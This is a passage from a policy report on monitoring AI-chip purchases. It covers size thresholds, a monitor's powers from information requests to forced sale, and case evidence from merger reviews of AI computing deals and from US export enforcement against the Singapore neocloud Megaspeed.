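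Owners could also try to stay below a size threshold by physically splitting a cluster. MIRI's draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore a cluster of 24 chips. The draft also prohibits owners from breaking up a cluster or rotating chips between sites to avoid having them counted together.

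### Choosing the trigger

Absolute size is the simplest trigger, but the published thresholds differ by a factor of thousands. The prices below are extrapolated from MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the training times assume 40% utilisation.

| Source of the figure | H100-equivalents | Approximate price | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | $500,000 | 50 years |
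| US rule of November 2026 | 758 | $24 million | 386 days |
| One-megawatt data centre (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | 1,000 | $31 million | 293 days |
| Cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite from regulatory proposals | 101,000 | $3.2 billion | 3 days |

MIRI set its trigger as low as 16 H100s because its treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which that many chips would need about two years to reach under favourable assumptions. Few hobbyists own that many. But MIRI concedes that small clusters are hard to find. It expects the authorities to locate sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble, but it is unsure about 1,000 and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. Enforcing a trigger of 16 would therefore depend heavily on sales records and whistleblowers.

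Concentration and dangerous AI development need separate triggers. A trigger set as a share of supply, such as 10% of a quarter's worldwide sales, suits concentration because it rises automatically as the market grows. A trigger for dangerous AI development has to fall over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, while worldwide sales of computing power have recently grown about 2.5 times a year. If both trends continued for three years, a trigger of 1,000 chips would have to fall to 37 to catch the same capability, but rise to about 15,600 to represent the same share of sales.

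A buyer's growth rate can reveal a change in its plans before its total becomes large. A trigger based on growth needs a minimum size, or it would flag a university that went from 10 chips to 100. A trigger based on ownership needs no minimum and matters most for detecting diversion. A sale to a company with a barred parent should prompt a review even if it involves only eight chips, and so should a later change in a buyer's ownership, even though no chips move.

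Refusal of inspection is different because it follows a request from the monitor. Under the draft treaty, a developer that withholds data about a medium-sized training run can lose permission for the run. If inspectors cannot establish what a cluster is doing, its operator must switch it off. Refusal is a fair reason for the monitor to move to its next power, provided the company first had a chance to offer another way of answering the question. It shouldn't count as proof of a violation, since an honest company may be protecting a customer's secrets.

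### The powers, from a question to a forced sale

The more a power would harm an innocent buyer, and the harder it is to reverse, the more evidence should be needed to use it. The table applies that principle to a national monitor. The five-day reply and 24-hour access come from the draft treaty, where they bind states. The other limits are suggestions.

| Power | Evidence it should require | Time limit | Appeal |
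| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | An alarm, or two records that disagree | 5 days to reply | The monitor, then a court |
| Inspection | A specific doubt that documents cannot settle | Access within 24 hours; findings within 10 days | A judge, before entry unless the chips could disappear |
| Hold | An alarm and a separate warning sign | 30 days, plus 30 more if a judge agrees | Hearing within 7 days |
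| Conditions | Harm is more likely than not without them | 12 months, renewable | Tribunal; the conditions apply meanwhile |
| Refusal | Strong evidence that no condition would prevent the harm | Decision before the hold ends | Tribunal, then a court; new facts allow a new application |
| Suspension of service | Strong evidence of a barred or dangerous use | 14 days, unless a judge extends it | Hearing within 3 days |
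| Forced disposal | Proof of a violation at a full hearing, and no milder remedy | 6 months to sell | Court; no sale until the appeal ends |

The effect of a missed deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. If a hold continues until the monitor decides, a slow monitor can block a deal without giving a reason. If the hold lapses at the deadline, the monitor loses its chance to act, which gives it a reason to be quick.

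MIRI's draft treaty needs no separate hold because every transfer must wait for approval. States give at least 14 days' notice, and the treaty's technical body decides whether the transfer can go ahead. It would normally approve transfers of chips to member states and deny transfers elsewhere. This catches deals that set off no alarm, but the body would also have to rule on thousands of harmless transfers.

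Conditions can require the buyer to keep chips at a named site, accept location checks or report large training runs. The draft treaty also allows limits on the speed of links between chips, because training currently needs much faster links than running a finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such limits will keep working. They cite Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training about a hundredfold with comparable results. Such progress would do less to weaken a duty to report training runs, though that duty depends on buyers reporting honestly.

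Access to rented chips is easy to suspend, which is partly why Egan and Heim preferred targeted controls on cloud access to a blanket ban. For chips the buyer owns, Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing. The chip performs a fixed number of operations, then slows down or stops until its owner enters a new licence, which an authority can refuse to issue. By one estimate they cite, a firmware version could work on existing chips within a year, but a well-funded owner might tamper with it or forge a licence. Whoever controlled the licences would also have power over every chip that needed one.

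Forced disposal is the most drastic of these powers. MIRI's proposed treaty would let its governing council require a state to give up AI hardware. For the United States, MIRI suggests using eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. MIRI also proposes a milder option for small clusters, which is to move the chips to a monitored data centre and let the owner keep using them remotely. A national monitor should try that first, because it removes the chips from an unsafe place without depriving the owner of their use.

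### One order from notification to decision

Larch and Tern are two invented data-centre companies. The monitor uses the cumulative-sum rule with the earlier settings, so it adds up purchases above 1,500 chips a month and raises an alarm when the sum passes 4,000. All the chips are H100s.

| Day | Event | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A server maker reports an order from Larch, for delivery on day 45 | 2,400 |
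| 1 | Larch's own sum reaches only 900 | 2,400 |
| 2 | The monitor links Larch to Tern through a director and a bank account; their joint sum is 4,200, which raises the alarm | 4,300 this month, 2,900 last month |
| 3 | The monitor asks both companies who owns them and where the chips will go | 2,400 |
| 8 | Larch names a three-megawatt site, which has power for about 3,000 chips and already houses 2,000 | 1,400 more than the site can run |
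| 9 | The monitor holds the delivery, until day 39 at the latest | 2,400 |
| 12 | Inspectors visit the site | 2,000 expected |

The joint sum comes from two months of orders. Last month Larch ordered 1,000 chips and Tern 1,900, which together is 1,400 above the reference value. This month they ordered 2,400 and 1,900, which adds another 2,800 to the sum. Neither company would have set off an alarm alone. The alarm by itself justified only questions. The monitor imposed the hold after it found a second warning sign in Larch's answer.

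Suppose the inspectors find all 2,000 chips and a new hall with its own four-megawatt grid connection. The companies admit that they share an owner, and they name their customer, a weather-forecasting firm that passes the checks. On day 24 the monitor releases the order on condition that the two companies report as one buyer from then on. The chips arrive on day 45 as planned, so the hold has given Larch some paperwork but no delay. With only the 14 days' notice in MIRI's draft, delivery would have been due on day 14, and the same review would have delayed an honest buyer by ten days.

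Now suppose the inspectors find 900 chips instead of 2,000. Larch can't account for the rest, and bank records show that most of the money for the new order came from a company on the Entity List, the US list of parties that sellers need a licence to send controlled goods to. The monitor refuses the deal on day 30, and the server maker sells the 2,400 chips to someone else.

Even then, the monitor has stopped only a third of the 7,200 chips that the two companies ordered in two months, because the other 4,800 had already arrived. Linking the companies earlier would not have raised the alarm sooner, because their combined total was only 1,800 before Larch's latest order. An ownership trigger could have, because the undisclosed connection was a reason to ask questions a month earlier, whatever the number of chips.

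### National and international versions

A national monitor can rely on courts, police and customs officers, and can act at home without another government's consent. Egan and Heim put their scheme in the US Commerce Department for reasons like these, since many of the largest cloud providers were American and already subject to US regulation. They still wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, because customers could otherwise move to a foreign provider.

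*Model Legislation* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, proposed a broader national scheme. Its draft bill for Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, provided for permits for AI development, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The draft had no congressional sponsors when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in a forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). In 2025 the Center published a second model bill, the Responsible AI Act.

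Emergency powers would let an authority skip the early steps, for instance by suspending a service before requesting any information. That makes sense if a dangerous training run is days from completion, but an authority could also call an ordinary dispute an emergency. A short expiry date limits the harm from such misuse. MIRI's draft sets one for urgent changes to its thresholds. The head of the technical body can make these changes alone, but they lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approves them.

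In Al Ramiah and colleagues' global scheme, an international technical body would maintain the registry, set standards and flag suspicious patterns, but it might have no formal authority over states. National agencies would handle enforcement by refusing export licences, seizing undeclared chips or cutting off supplies of chip-making tools and firmware updates. A government that wanted to protect one of its own companies could ignore the body's warnings.

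MIRI's treaty would bind states much more tightly. A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and persistent violators could face sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. However, the council would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. To partly compensate, the treaty would have each country run its own verification, using its intelligence services and all the data that the technical body collects. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

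How much international agreement a monitor needs depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. For diversion, a registry run by allied countries would cover most of the supply because the supply chain is so concentrated. A national competition authority can address much of the market concentration problem when the buyers operate in its market. A national scheme is weakest against dangerous AI development, because a developer could train the same model in another country and the effects could reach everyone.

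### Objections and replies

Better algorithms make chip counts a weaker guide to what a developer can build. The threefold annual fall in the compute needed that MIRI cites is an average, and single advances can be larger. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the thresholds regularly, and would lower them whenever a model matched earlier results with less compute. MIRI argues that lowering the thresholds would eventually mean monitoring consumer computers, which it considers undesirable and perhaps impossible. It would therefore also restrict research into better AI algorithms, which is far more intrusive than watching chip sales.

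The objection is stronger for some of the three harms than for others. Better algorithms don't change whether a chip was smuggled or what share of supply a buyer holds. For dangerous AI development, chip counts should still indicate who is likely to reach a new capability first, because large buyers can use the better algorithms too. But the counts are much less help in finding the smaller developers who reach it two or three years later.

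Companies also have good reason to fear for their trade secrets. A registry would show when a developer was preparing a large training run, which cloud company it preferred and where its data centres were. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of compute governance, and they recommend privacy-preserving technology and an exemption for small-scale computing. Egan and Heim argue that cloud providers already know how much computing their customers use, so their scheme needs no privacy trade-off. That holds only while the information stays with the provider, because once a government office collects the same figures from every provider, one leak would expose the whole market.

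A monitor could limit the damage to confidentiality by collecting chip counts and owners but no code or training data, and by leaving customers' names with the provider until an alarm is raised. MIRI's draft also has confidentiality rules, but it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the US and Chinese governments. Companies in both countries would find that hard to accept.

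The power to stop deliveries is open to abuse. A government could hold up chips for a company that had criticised it, and large cloud companies could lobby for rules that only they can afford to follow. MIRI admits that parts of its plan could serve authoritarian ends, and suggests multilateral control, a narrow legal mandate and transparency as safeguards. But it mainly argues that the present course is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. That argument will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant or unlikely. Sastry and colleagues offer more useful advice for an ordinary monitor. They would use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs, and would periodically review the list of controlled technologies. Publishing the reasons for each refusal and giving buyers a right of appeal to someone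 outside the monitor would make selective treatment easier to expose.

Investors might also put less money into data centres if a monitor could stop their chip orders. MIRI accepts that its treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A national monitor's holds would cost much less. The 2,400 chips in Larch's order are worth about $75 million at 2025 prices. A mistaken 30-day hold would lose Larch about $3.5 million in revenue, or 4.6% of the purchase price, assuming each chip would have rented for $2 an hour. If one harmless order in 20 were held this way, the average cost per order would be about 0.2% of the price. The two-stage test described earlier holds only about one harmless order in 400, which would reduce the average to around 0.01%.

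These averages don't show how unevenly the burden falls. Lenders can price a 30-day delay, but not an open-ended one. A cloud company with dozens of orders under way can absorb a mistaken hold, while a new firm that has borrowed to buy its first 2,400 chips may miss a loan payment. Holds could therefore increase market concentration even when the monitor meant them to prevent diversion. Compensation for groundless holds would help smaller buyers. Advance clearance for buyers with a good record would also reduce delays, but the companies with the longest records are mostly already large.

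## Case evidence: competition reviews of AI computing deals

United States competition law automatically puts large mergers on hold so that the authorities can review them in advance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, the companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026). Congress wanted to stop "midnight mergers", which companies negotiated in secret and announced just before or after completing them, according to the FTC (1996). Advance notice lets the agencies ask a court for an injunction while the two businesses are still separate.

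The Act covers acquisitions of assets and voting securities, with exemptions, but most compute changes hands in ways that fall outside its scope.

### What US companies have to notify

Since 17 February 2026, a deal has needed a filing only if it is worth more than $133.9 million. The parties' size also matters, but only for deals worth up to $535.5 million (Cleary Gottlieb, *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced*, 2026). Such a deal generally needs a filing only if one party has annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million (WilmerHale, *2026 HSR Threshold*, 2026).

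At the 2025 price of about $31,250 per H100, $133.9 million buys roughly 4,285 chips. Large cloud companies order far more than that, but they do not have to report the purchases, because the Act exempts goods "transferred in the ordinary course of business". The FTC's rule on this exemption, 16 CFR 802.1, has had its present structure since 1996. The exemption does not cover the sale of all or most of an "operating unit", such as a factory, shop or product line that the seller runs as a business. Otherwise, new goods are exempt whatever their value, and used equipment is exempt in four situations, most of which concern dealers, leasing companies and sellers that are upgrading.

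The table applies the rule to deals large enough to meet the thresholds. The rule was written long before AI chips existed, so the entries are interpretations of its text, not FTC decisions.

| Deal | Filing needed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA sells 20,000 new chips to a cloud company | No | New goods |
| A company resells chips that it ordered but never used | No | Still new goods |
| A cloud company sells old chips after installing better ones | No | The seller is replacing its capacity |
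| An AI developer shuts a site and sells its used chips to a rival | Probably | The seller is giving up capacity |
| A cloud company buys a neocloud's data centre, chips and customer contracts | Yes | Operating unit |
| An AI developer rents a data centre's whole output for five years | Probably not | The developer acquires a service |

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Buying one resembles the purchase of a railcar-leasing business described in a query the FTC has published. That purchase included the railcars and their leases. The writer thought the railcars alone would qualify for the exemption for used goods, but that the exemption did not apply because the buyer was taking over the whole business. On that view, buying 10,000 rented-out chips together with the company that rents them out could require a filing, while buying 10,000 new chips from the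 factory would not.

The FTC exempted new goods because such purchases normally add to productive capacity and leave the seller as able to compete as before. NVIDIA can still compete after a large sale because it can make more chips. The reasoning is less convincing for other buyers when chips are scarce, since one company's large order may make its rivals wait another year. The FTC also based the exemption on competition alone, without judging the risks of diversion or dangerous AI development.

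The Act is less likely to cover rented capacity. In its discussion of equipment dealers, the FTC treats the "beneficial owner", the party that will get the benefits and bear the risks of owning the goods, as the true buyer. This prevents a buyer from hiding behind a broker, which a chip monitor would also need to prevent. But a customer that rents chips by the hour never becomes their beneficial owner. A lease for the chips' whole working life might count as an acquisition, but an ordinary capacity contract probably would not, even one worth billions of dollars.

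When a cloud company invests in an AI developer, whether it must file for competition review depends on the stake it acquires. A minority holding of voting shares can require a filing. A stake in a limited liability company requires one only if it gives control, which means a right to at least half the profits, or half the assets if the company is dissolved. Neither test depends on how much computing capacity the investor provides in return.

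Lowering the size threshold would not make every deal reportable. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes an earlier FTC study, which found that the five largest US technology companies completed 616 deals between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report. Of these, 94 exceeded the size threshold but were exempt from filing for other reasons. Either agency can still challenge unreported deals under competition law, but it has to find out about them some other way.

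### The fight over the filing form

The FTC tried to get more information from the filings it does receive by expanding its form, which from 10 February 2025 required more documents and written explanations. Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* (2026) reports that business groups sued, arguing that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not justified the burden. A federal court in Texas struck the form down on 12 February 2026, and an appeals court refused on 19 March to suspend that ruling.

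The FTC now accepts filings on the form used before the 2025 change, according to its notice to companies, quoted by Mondaq (2026). The FTC has appealed the ruling, and the older rules apply in the meantime, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026). The ruling changed what companies must submit, but not the filing thresholds or the waiting period.

The court's reasoning would make it harder to add questions about compute to the merger form. The government had estimated that the new form would take companies 239,020 extra hours and cost them $139.3 million, and the court could find no benefit to justify this. According to FBT Gibbons' *HSR Process Reversion* (2026), the court noted that the FTC had no evidence of illegal mergers that it had missed with the old form and would catch with the new one. Such evidence is hard to produce because an agency seldom learns what it missed,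 but an agency that wanted to collect details of capacity contracts through merger filings would face the same demand for it. It would be safer for Congress to require companies to report these details by statute.

### Microsoft and OpenAI in the UK

The UK does not generally require companies to notify mergers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks for deals itself and can call them in for review. It has jurisdiction over a "relevant merger situation", in which two businesses come under common ownership or control and the deal meets a test based on UK turnover or a combined 25% share of supply. If the merger is already complete, the CMA normally has four months from when the important facts become public to refer it for an in-depth investigation.

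Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* describes three levels of "control" in UK law. The lowest is material influence, which an investor can have through the ability to block the company's plans. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide the company's policy in practice. The highest is legal control, which usually comes with a majority of the votes. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

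Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. The CMA did not think this worth investigating, because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, it sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that. By then it was too late to review how Microsoft first acquired that influence, according to a footnote in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

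In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and within days he returned to his post with a largely new board. The CMA suspected that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI might have increased to de facto control. It asked for comments on 8 December 2023 and announced its decision on 5 March 2025. The official inquiry had begun only the day before the decision, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), so nearly all the work took place before the statutory process started.

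The CMA examined investment, compute and intellectual property as possible sources of control. It accepts that a compute contract can give a supplier material influence or even control, especially if the contract is exclusive. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, and the CMA found that this allowed Microsoft to put significant pressure on OpenAI. On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced new terms. Microsoft would have the first chance to supply new capacity, and OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. It remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

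The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but could not decide OpenAI's policy. It gave particular weight to changes that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for compute. Since the level of control had not changed, there was no new merger and the CMA had no jurisdiction. It therefore never decided whether the partnership harmed competition, and said its finding did not mean there were no concerns.

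Better data on chip purchases alone would not have changed the result. The CMA knew about the 2019 and 2023 investments, and the law stopped it from going back to the first. Continuous data could have shown OpenAI's dependence growing as it used more of Microsoft's computing capacity, but the legal test is whether the level of control has changed, and dependence can grow under an old contract without such a change.

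The case also gives a reason to treat companies' declarations with caution. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its potential levers over five critical inputs. The published decision omits most of the details of these examples. Much of the CMA's evidence came from the companies' internal documents, which a chip registry would not contain.

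### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC instead ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to hand over information, without accusing them of anything. Its staff published their report on 17 January 2025. The FTC counts $13.75 billion of publicly reported investment by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic, and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic, which comes to $24.3 billion.

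Not every term appeared in every partnership, but the staff found these:

- Cloud companies received significant equity and a share of certain revenue, and the agreements left open a full takeover later.
- Some cloud companies had rights to be consulted, exclusive or preferential treatment, or possible influence through board seats.
- AI developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services.
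- AI developers got discounted compute, while the cloud companies got access to intellectual property and to financial and performance data.
- The partners planned to design chips together, and could place engineers in each other's companies.

The spending commitments matter most to a compute monitor because they tie an investment to computing capacity, much as payment in computing credit does. The FTC staff call this arrangement "circular spending" and say it may reduce the investor's potential loss. The contract shows years in advance where the developer will train its models, while a record of chip sales would show only that the cloud company had bought more chips.

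Sales records also miss chips that their designers don't sell. In January 2025, outsiders could use the AI chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft only through those companies' clouds. A registry that recorded chips from their first sale would have had no entry for them, so the designers would need to register the chips themselves.

The staff identified three risks. Cloud companies might limit other developers' access to compute, contracts and technical barriers might make it hard for developers to change suppliers, and cloud companies might use their partners' confidential information to build competing products. The staff did not conclude that any of this had happened or that anyone had broken the law. The study covered only three partnerships, so it doesn't show how common these terms are in smaller deals.

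The report's findings were soon out of date, since the companies had supplied information only up to September 2024. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic that November, and Microsoft announced the end of its general exclusivity over OpenAI's new capacity four days after the report came out. A standing monitor would have received the amended contract as a routine update.

### Small deals, licences and hired teams

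NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai shows how authorities can review a deal that falls below the EU's turnover thresholds. Run:ai, an Israeli company, made software that shares a pool of AI chips among many users and tasks. NVIDIA announced the acquisition on 24 April 2024. Italy's competition authority can call in smaller deals that pose a concrete risk to competition, up to six months after completion. It called in this one and referred it to the European Commission, which accepted the case on 31 October.

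Referrals had just become harder. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that the Commission could not accept a merger referral from a national authority that had no power to review the merger under its own law. Italy had that power and could refer the Run:ai deal, but an authority with only fixed turnover thresholds could not have done so. NVIDIA later challenged the referral in the EU's General Court.

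The European Commission approved NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai without conditions on 20 December 2024. It thought NVIDIA probably dominated the market for data-centre graphics chips, but found that customers would still have credible alternatives to Run:ai's software. That software makes chips easier to use, and the purchase did not itself transfer a stock of chips. NVIDIA could sell any number of chips to one European customer without a merger review.

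Other deals don't involve buying a company. The FTC describes a pattern from 2024 in which a large technology company hires a start-up's experts, licenses its technology and pays a fee. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March, Amazon with Adept in June and Google with Character.AI in August. The CMA asserted jurisdiction over the Inflection deal because it considered the team and its know-how to be a business, then cleared the deal.

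A larger example followed on 24 December 2025, when the chip designer Groq announced that NVIDIA had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Groq's founder and other senior staff moved to NVIDIA, while Groq remained a separate company. CNBC put the value at about $20 billion. In the United States, a non-exclusive licence generally needs no merger filing because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. But a chip designer that loses its founder and senior engineers may become a much weaker competitor, and no chip registry would record the change.

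### How long the reviews took

The last column compares the dates with the pace at which companies add compute, using the earlier estimate that the largest AI data centre grows by a factor of 3.3 each year.

| Review | Start and end | Days | What changed meanwhile | Growth of the largest site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMA on Microsoft and OpenAI | 8 December 2023 to 5 March 2025 | 453 | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion and gained the right to use other compute suppliers | 4.4 times |
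| FTC partnership study | 25 January 2024 to 17 January 2025 | 358 | Amazon doubled its investment in Anthropic | 3.2 times |
| European Commission on NVIDIA and Run:ai | 24 April to 20 December 2024 | 240 | The Court of Justice restricted referrals | 2.2 times |

The three periods measure different things. The Run:ai period starts at the announcement of the deal, and the Commission needed only 50 days once it had accepted the referral. The FTC was conducting a study and had no deal to approve or block. The CMA spent 453 days (about 14 months, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025)) on a preliminary question about jurisdiction, and a full investigation of the effects on competition would have taken more time.

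Microsoft and OpenAI kept working together during the UK review, so its length did not leave data centres empty. But the partnership changed while the CMA was assessing it. Between December 2023 and January 2025, OpenAI's board grew from four members to ten, and Microsoft gained and then gave up the right to send an observer. OpenAI also depended much more on Microsoft for compute in the summer of 2024 than it did later, so a decision that summer might have gone the other way.

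### Should authorities step in earlier?

According to the FTC's announcement of the report, Lina Khan, who chaired the agency during the study, argued that partnerships with large technology firms can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key AI inputs. The UK case supports her on timing, because the CMA had reasons to ignore a $1 billion investment in 2019 and could no longer review the original stake by the time the partnership looked important. The CMA would have learned little from a duty to notify. A more useful power would have let it reopen the case when a compute contract passed a certain size or when one supplier provided most of a developer's capacity.

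Such a power would lead some investors to invest less or demand better terms, because a deal cleared in one year might be reviewed again several years later. Limiting the power to the compute contract would reduce the risk to investors. The authority could then end an exclusive arrangement without forcing anyone to sell a stake.

Opponents of early intervention can use the same case. If the CMA had blocked the 2019 investment, OpenAI might have lost the computing capacity behind its later models, and British customers might have had less choice. The exclusivity that caused concern was also relaxed without an order from the CMA, after OpenAI's demand for compute had grown rapidly. Easterbrook's followers expect this kind of self-correction.

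However, the companies negotiated the new terms while the investigation was open. OpenAI had given the CMA examples of Microsoft's pressure a few months before, and Microsoft had a good reason to look less controlling. The published decision doesn't show how much the investigation influenced the negotiations, so the case is weak evidence either that the market would have corrected the problem by itself or that an investigation is enough.

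The FTC study has provoked a similar argument. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* (2025) contends that the agency found nothing disturbing after a year's work. That overstates what the study could show, since it did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), joined by another commissioner, agreed with only part of the report and stressed AI's potential for innovation and growth. Ferguson became the FTC's chair a few days later, so an election could change the priorities of a monitor that depended on the agency's enthusiasm.

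Authorities can act quickly after a deal takes effect when the problem is a contract clause. They can order a supplier to stop enforcing exclusivity, and the customer can start looking for other capacity the next day. Microsoft and OpenAI relaxed such a clause without ending their partnership. Establishing the facts is slower, but a monitor that already held the contracts could save months. An order can't return a team of engineers to a start-up, however, so the case for advance review is stronger for hire-and-license deals like Groq's than for most capacity contracts.

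Many of the people making these arguments have a financial or institutional interest in the result. The US Chamber of Commerce, which brought the case against the FTC's form, is a lobby group funded largely by its member companies. CRA's *CMA closes its merger inquiry into the Microsoft/OpenAI partnership* states that Microsoft's economic advisers in the UK case came from a consultancy. The Lexington Institute has taken money from defence contractors, although that doesn't show who paid for its work on AI. On the other side, the FTC is a public body, but filing fees cover part of its budget, so it has some interest in a broad duty to notify.

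Governments can also pressure their own regulators. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suggested pressure to promote economic growth had influenced the UK decision. The published reasoning gives an ordinary legal explanation, and the critics' suspicion is hard to test because much of the evidence is redacted. A compute monitor would face the same suspicion whenever it cleared a politically important buyer, particularly if trade secrets prevented it from publishing its reasons in full.

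## Case evidence: export enforcement after chips have shipped

US export law still applies to a controlled chip after it is sold. BIS can therefore investigate an old deal without first showing that control of a company has changed, the question the CMA spent 453 days on. But the chips and most of the witnesses are usually abroad by the time BIS has doubts about a shipment, and it cannot order a foreign data centre to send anything back.

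### Visits, records, bans and penalties

An end-use check is a visit by a US official to find out whether the declared buyer received the goods and is using them as promised. The official needs the host government's consent and sees only what is in the building that day. Some companies pass a check by showing the equipment, then ship it elsewhere, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).

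BIS can also demand records, by subpoena if necessary, from companies that US courts can reach. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that BIS may go to the supplier first, so a buyer's transactions can come under review before anyone contacts the buyer.

Checks and subpoenas produce information. To stop further shipments, BIS has three main tools:

- A temporary denial order bars a party from dealing in goods under US export control for up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. BIS can issue one without warning if it considers the order necessary to prevent an imminent violation.
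- A private letter can require a supplier to get a licence before it sells to a named customer.
- An Entity List entry extends that requirement to every supplier of controlled goods, and BIS usually refuses the licence.

The temporary denial order is the closest thing in existing law to a hold. The Entity List is slower because a committee decides on additions. The committee's members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). The committee can list a company because of a significant risk, without proof of a violation. It adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one (Federal Register, 2024), so a mistaken listing is easier to make than to undo. Easterbrook worried about this kind of lasting false positive.

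BIS can fine companies, as it did when it fined the engineering group Bosch $36 million. The US Justice Department brings criminal cases and has to show that the accused broke the rules wilfully. A conviction for conspiring to violate the export control statute can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the department.

Congress gave BIS $191 million in fiscal year 2024 for all this work and for licensing. One customer in Southeast Asia was about to spend ten times that amount on NVIDIA hardware in a year.

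### Megaspeed's purchases and the first inquiries

Megaspeed is a neocloud based in Singapore. It was the overseas operation of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments, until 7Road split it off in 2023. In early 2024 Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

The earliest large shipment that The New York Times describes, dated 27 June 2024, contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips, which NVIDIA had designed for China and the US government restricted in late 2023. The seller was Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of Inspur, according to corporate records. Inspur, a large Chinese technology firm, had been on the Entity List since 2023, but legal experts told the newspaper that its US subsidiary could buy NVIDIA chips freely.

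Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of NVIDIA technology in three months and about $1 billion more in the next nine. Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments in the year to June 2025, or about four a week.

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that officials were concerned to find NVIDIA equipment still in boxes, and that the US then raised its concerns with NVIDIA, Malaysia and Singapore. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Singapore had begun its own investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies that February.

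The Commerce and Justice departments published their own chronology on 16 November 2026. According to it, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after monitoring for suspicious chip sales, and asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On 24 June 2025, BIS agents and local law enforcement officials carried out a check at Megaspeed in Singapore, and the agents interviewed its chief executive.

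NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained why at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. NVIDIA had tried to inspect its chips at Megaspeed and had come to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to see every box, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

In October 2025, four months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, NVIDIA told The New York Times that its staff had visited that week and found no evidence of diversion. It confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but didn't explain why. The statement may have been accurate, but a monitor that relied on it would have missed the most useful fact NVIDIA had, which was that NVIDIA itself had stopped the sales.

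### Seventeen months without a listing

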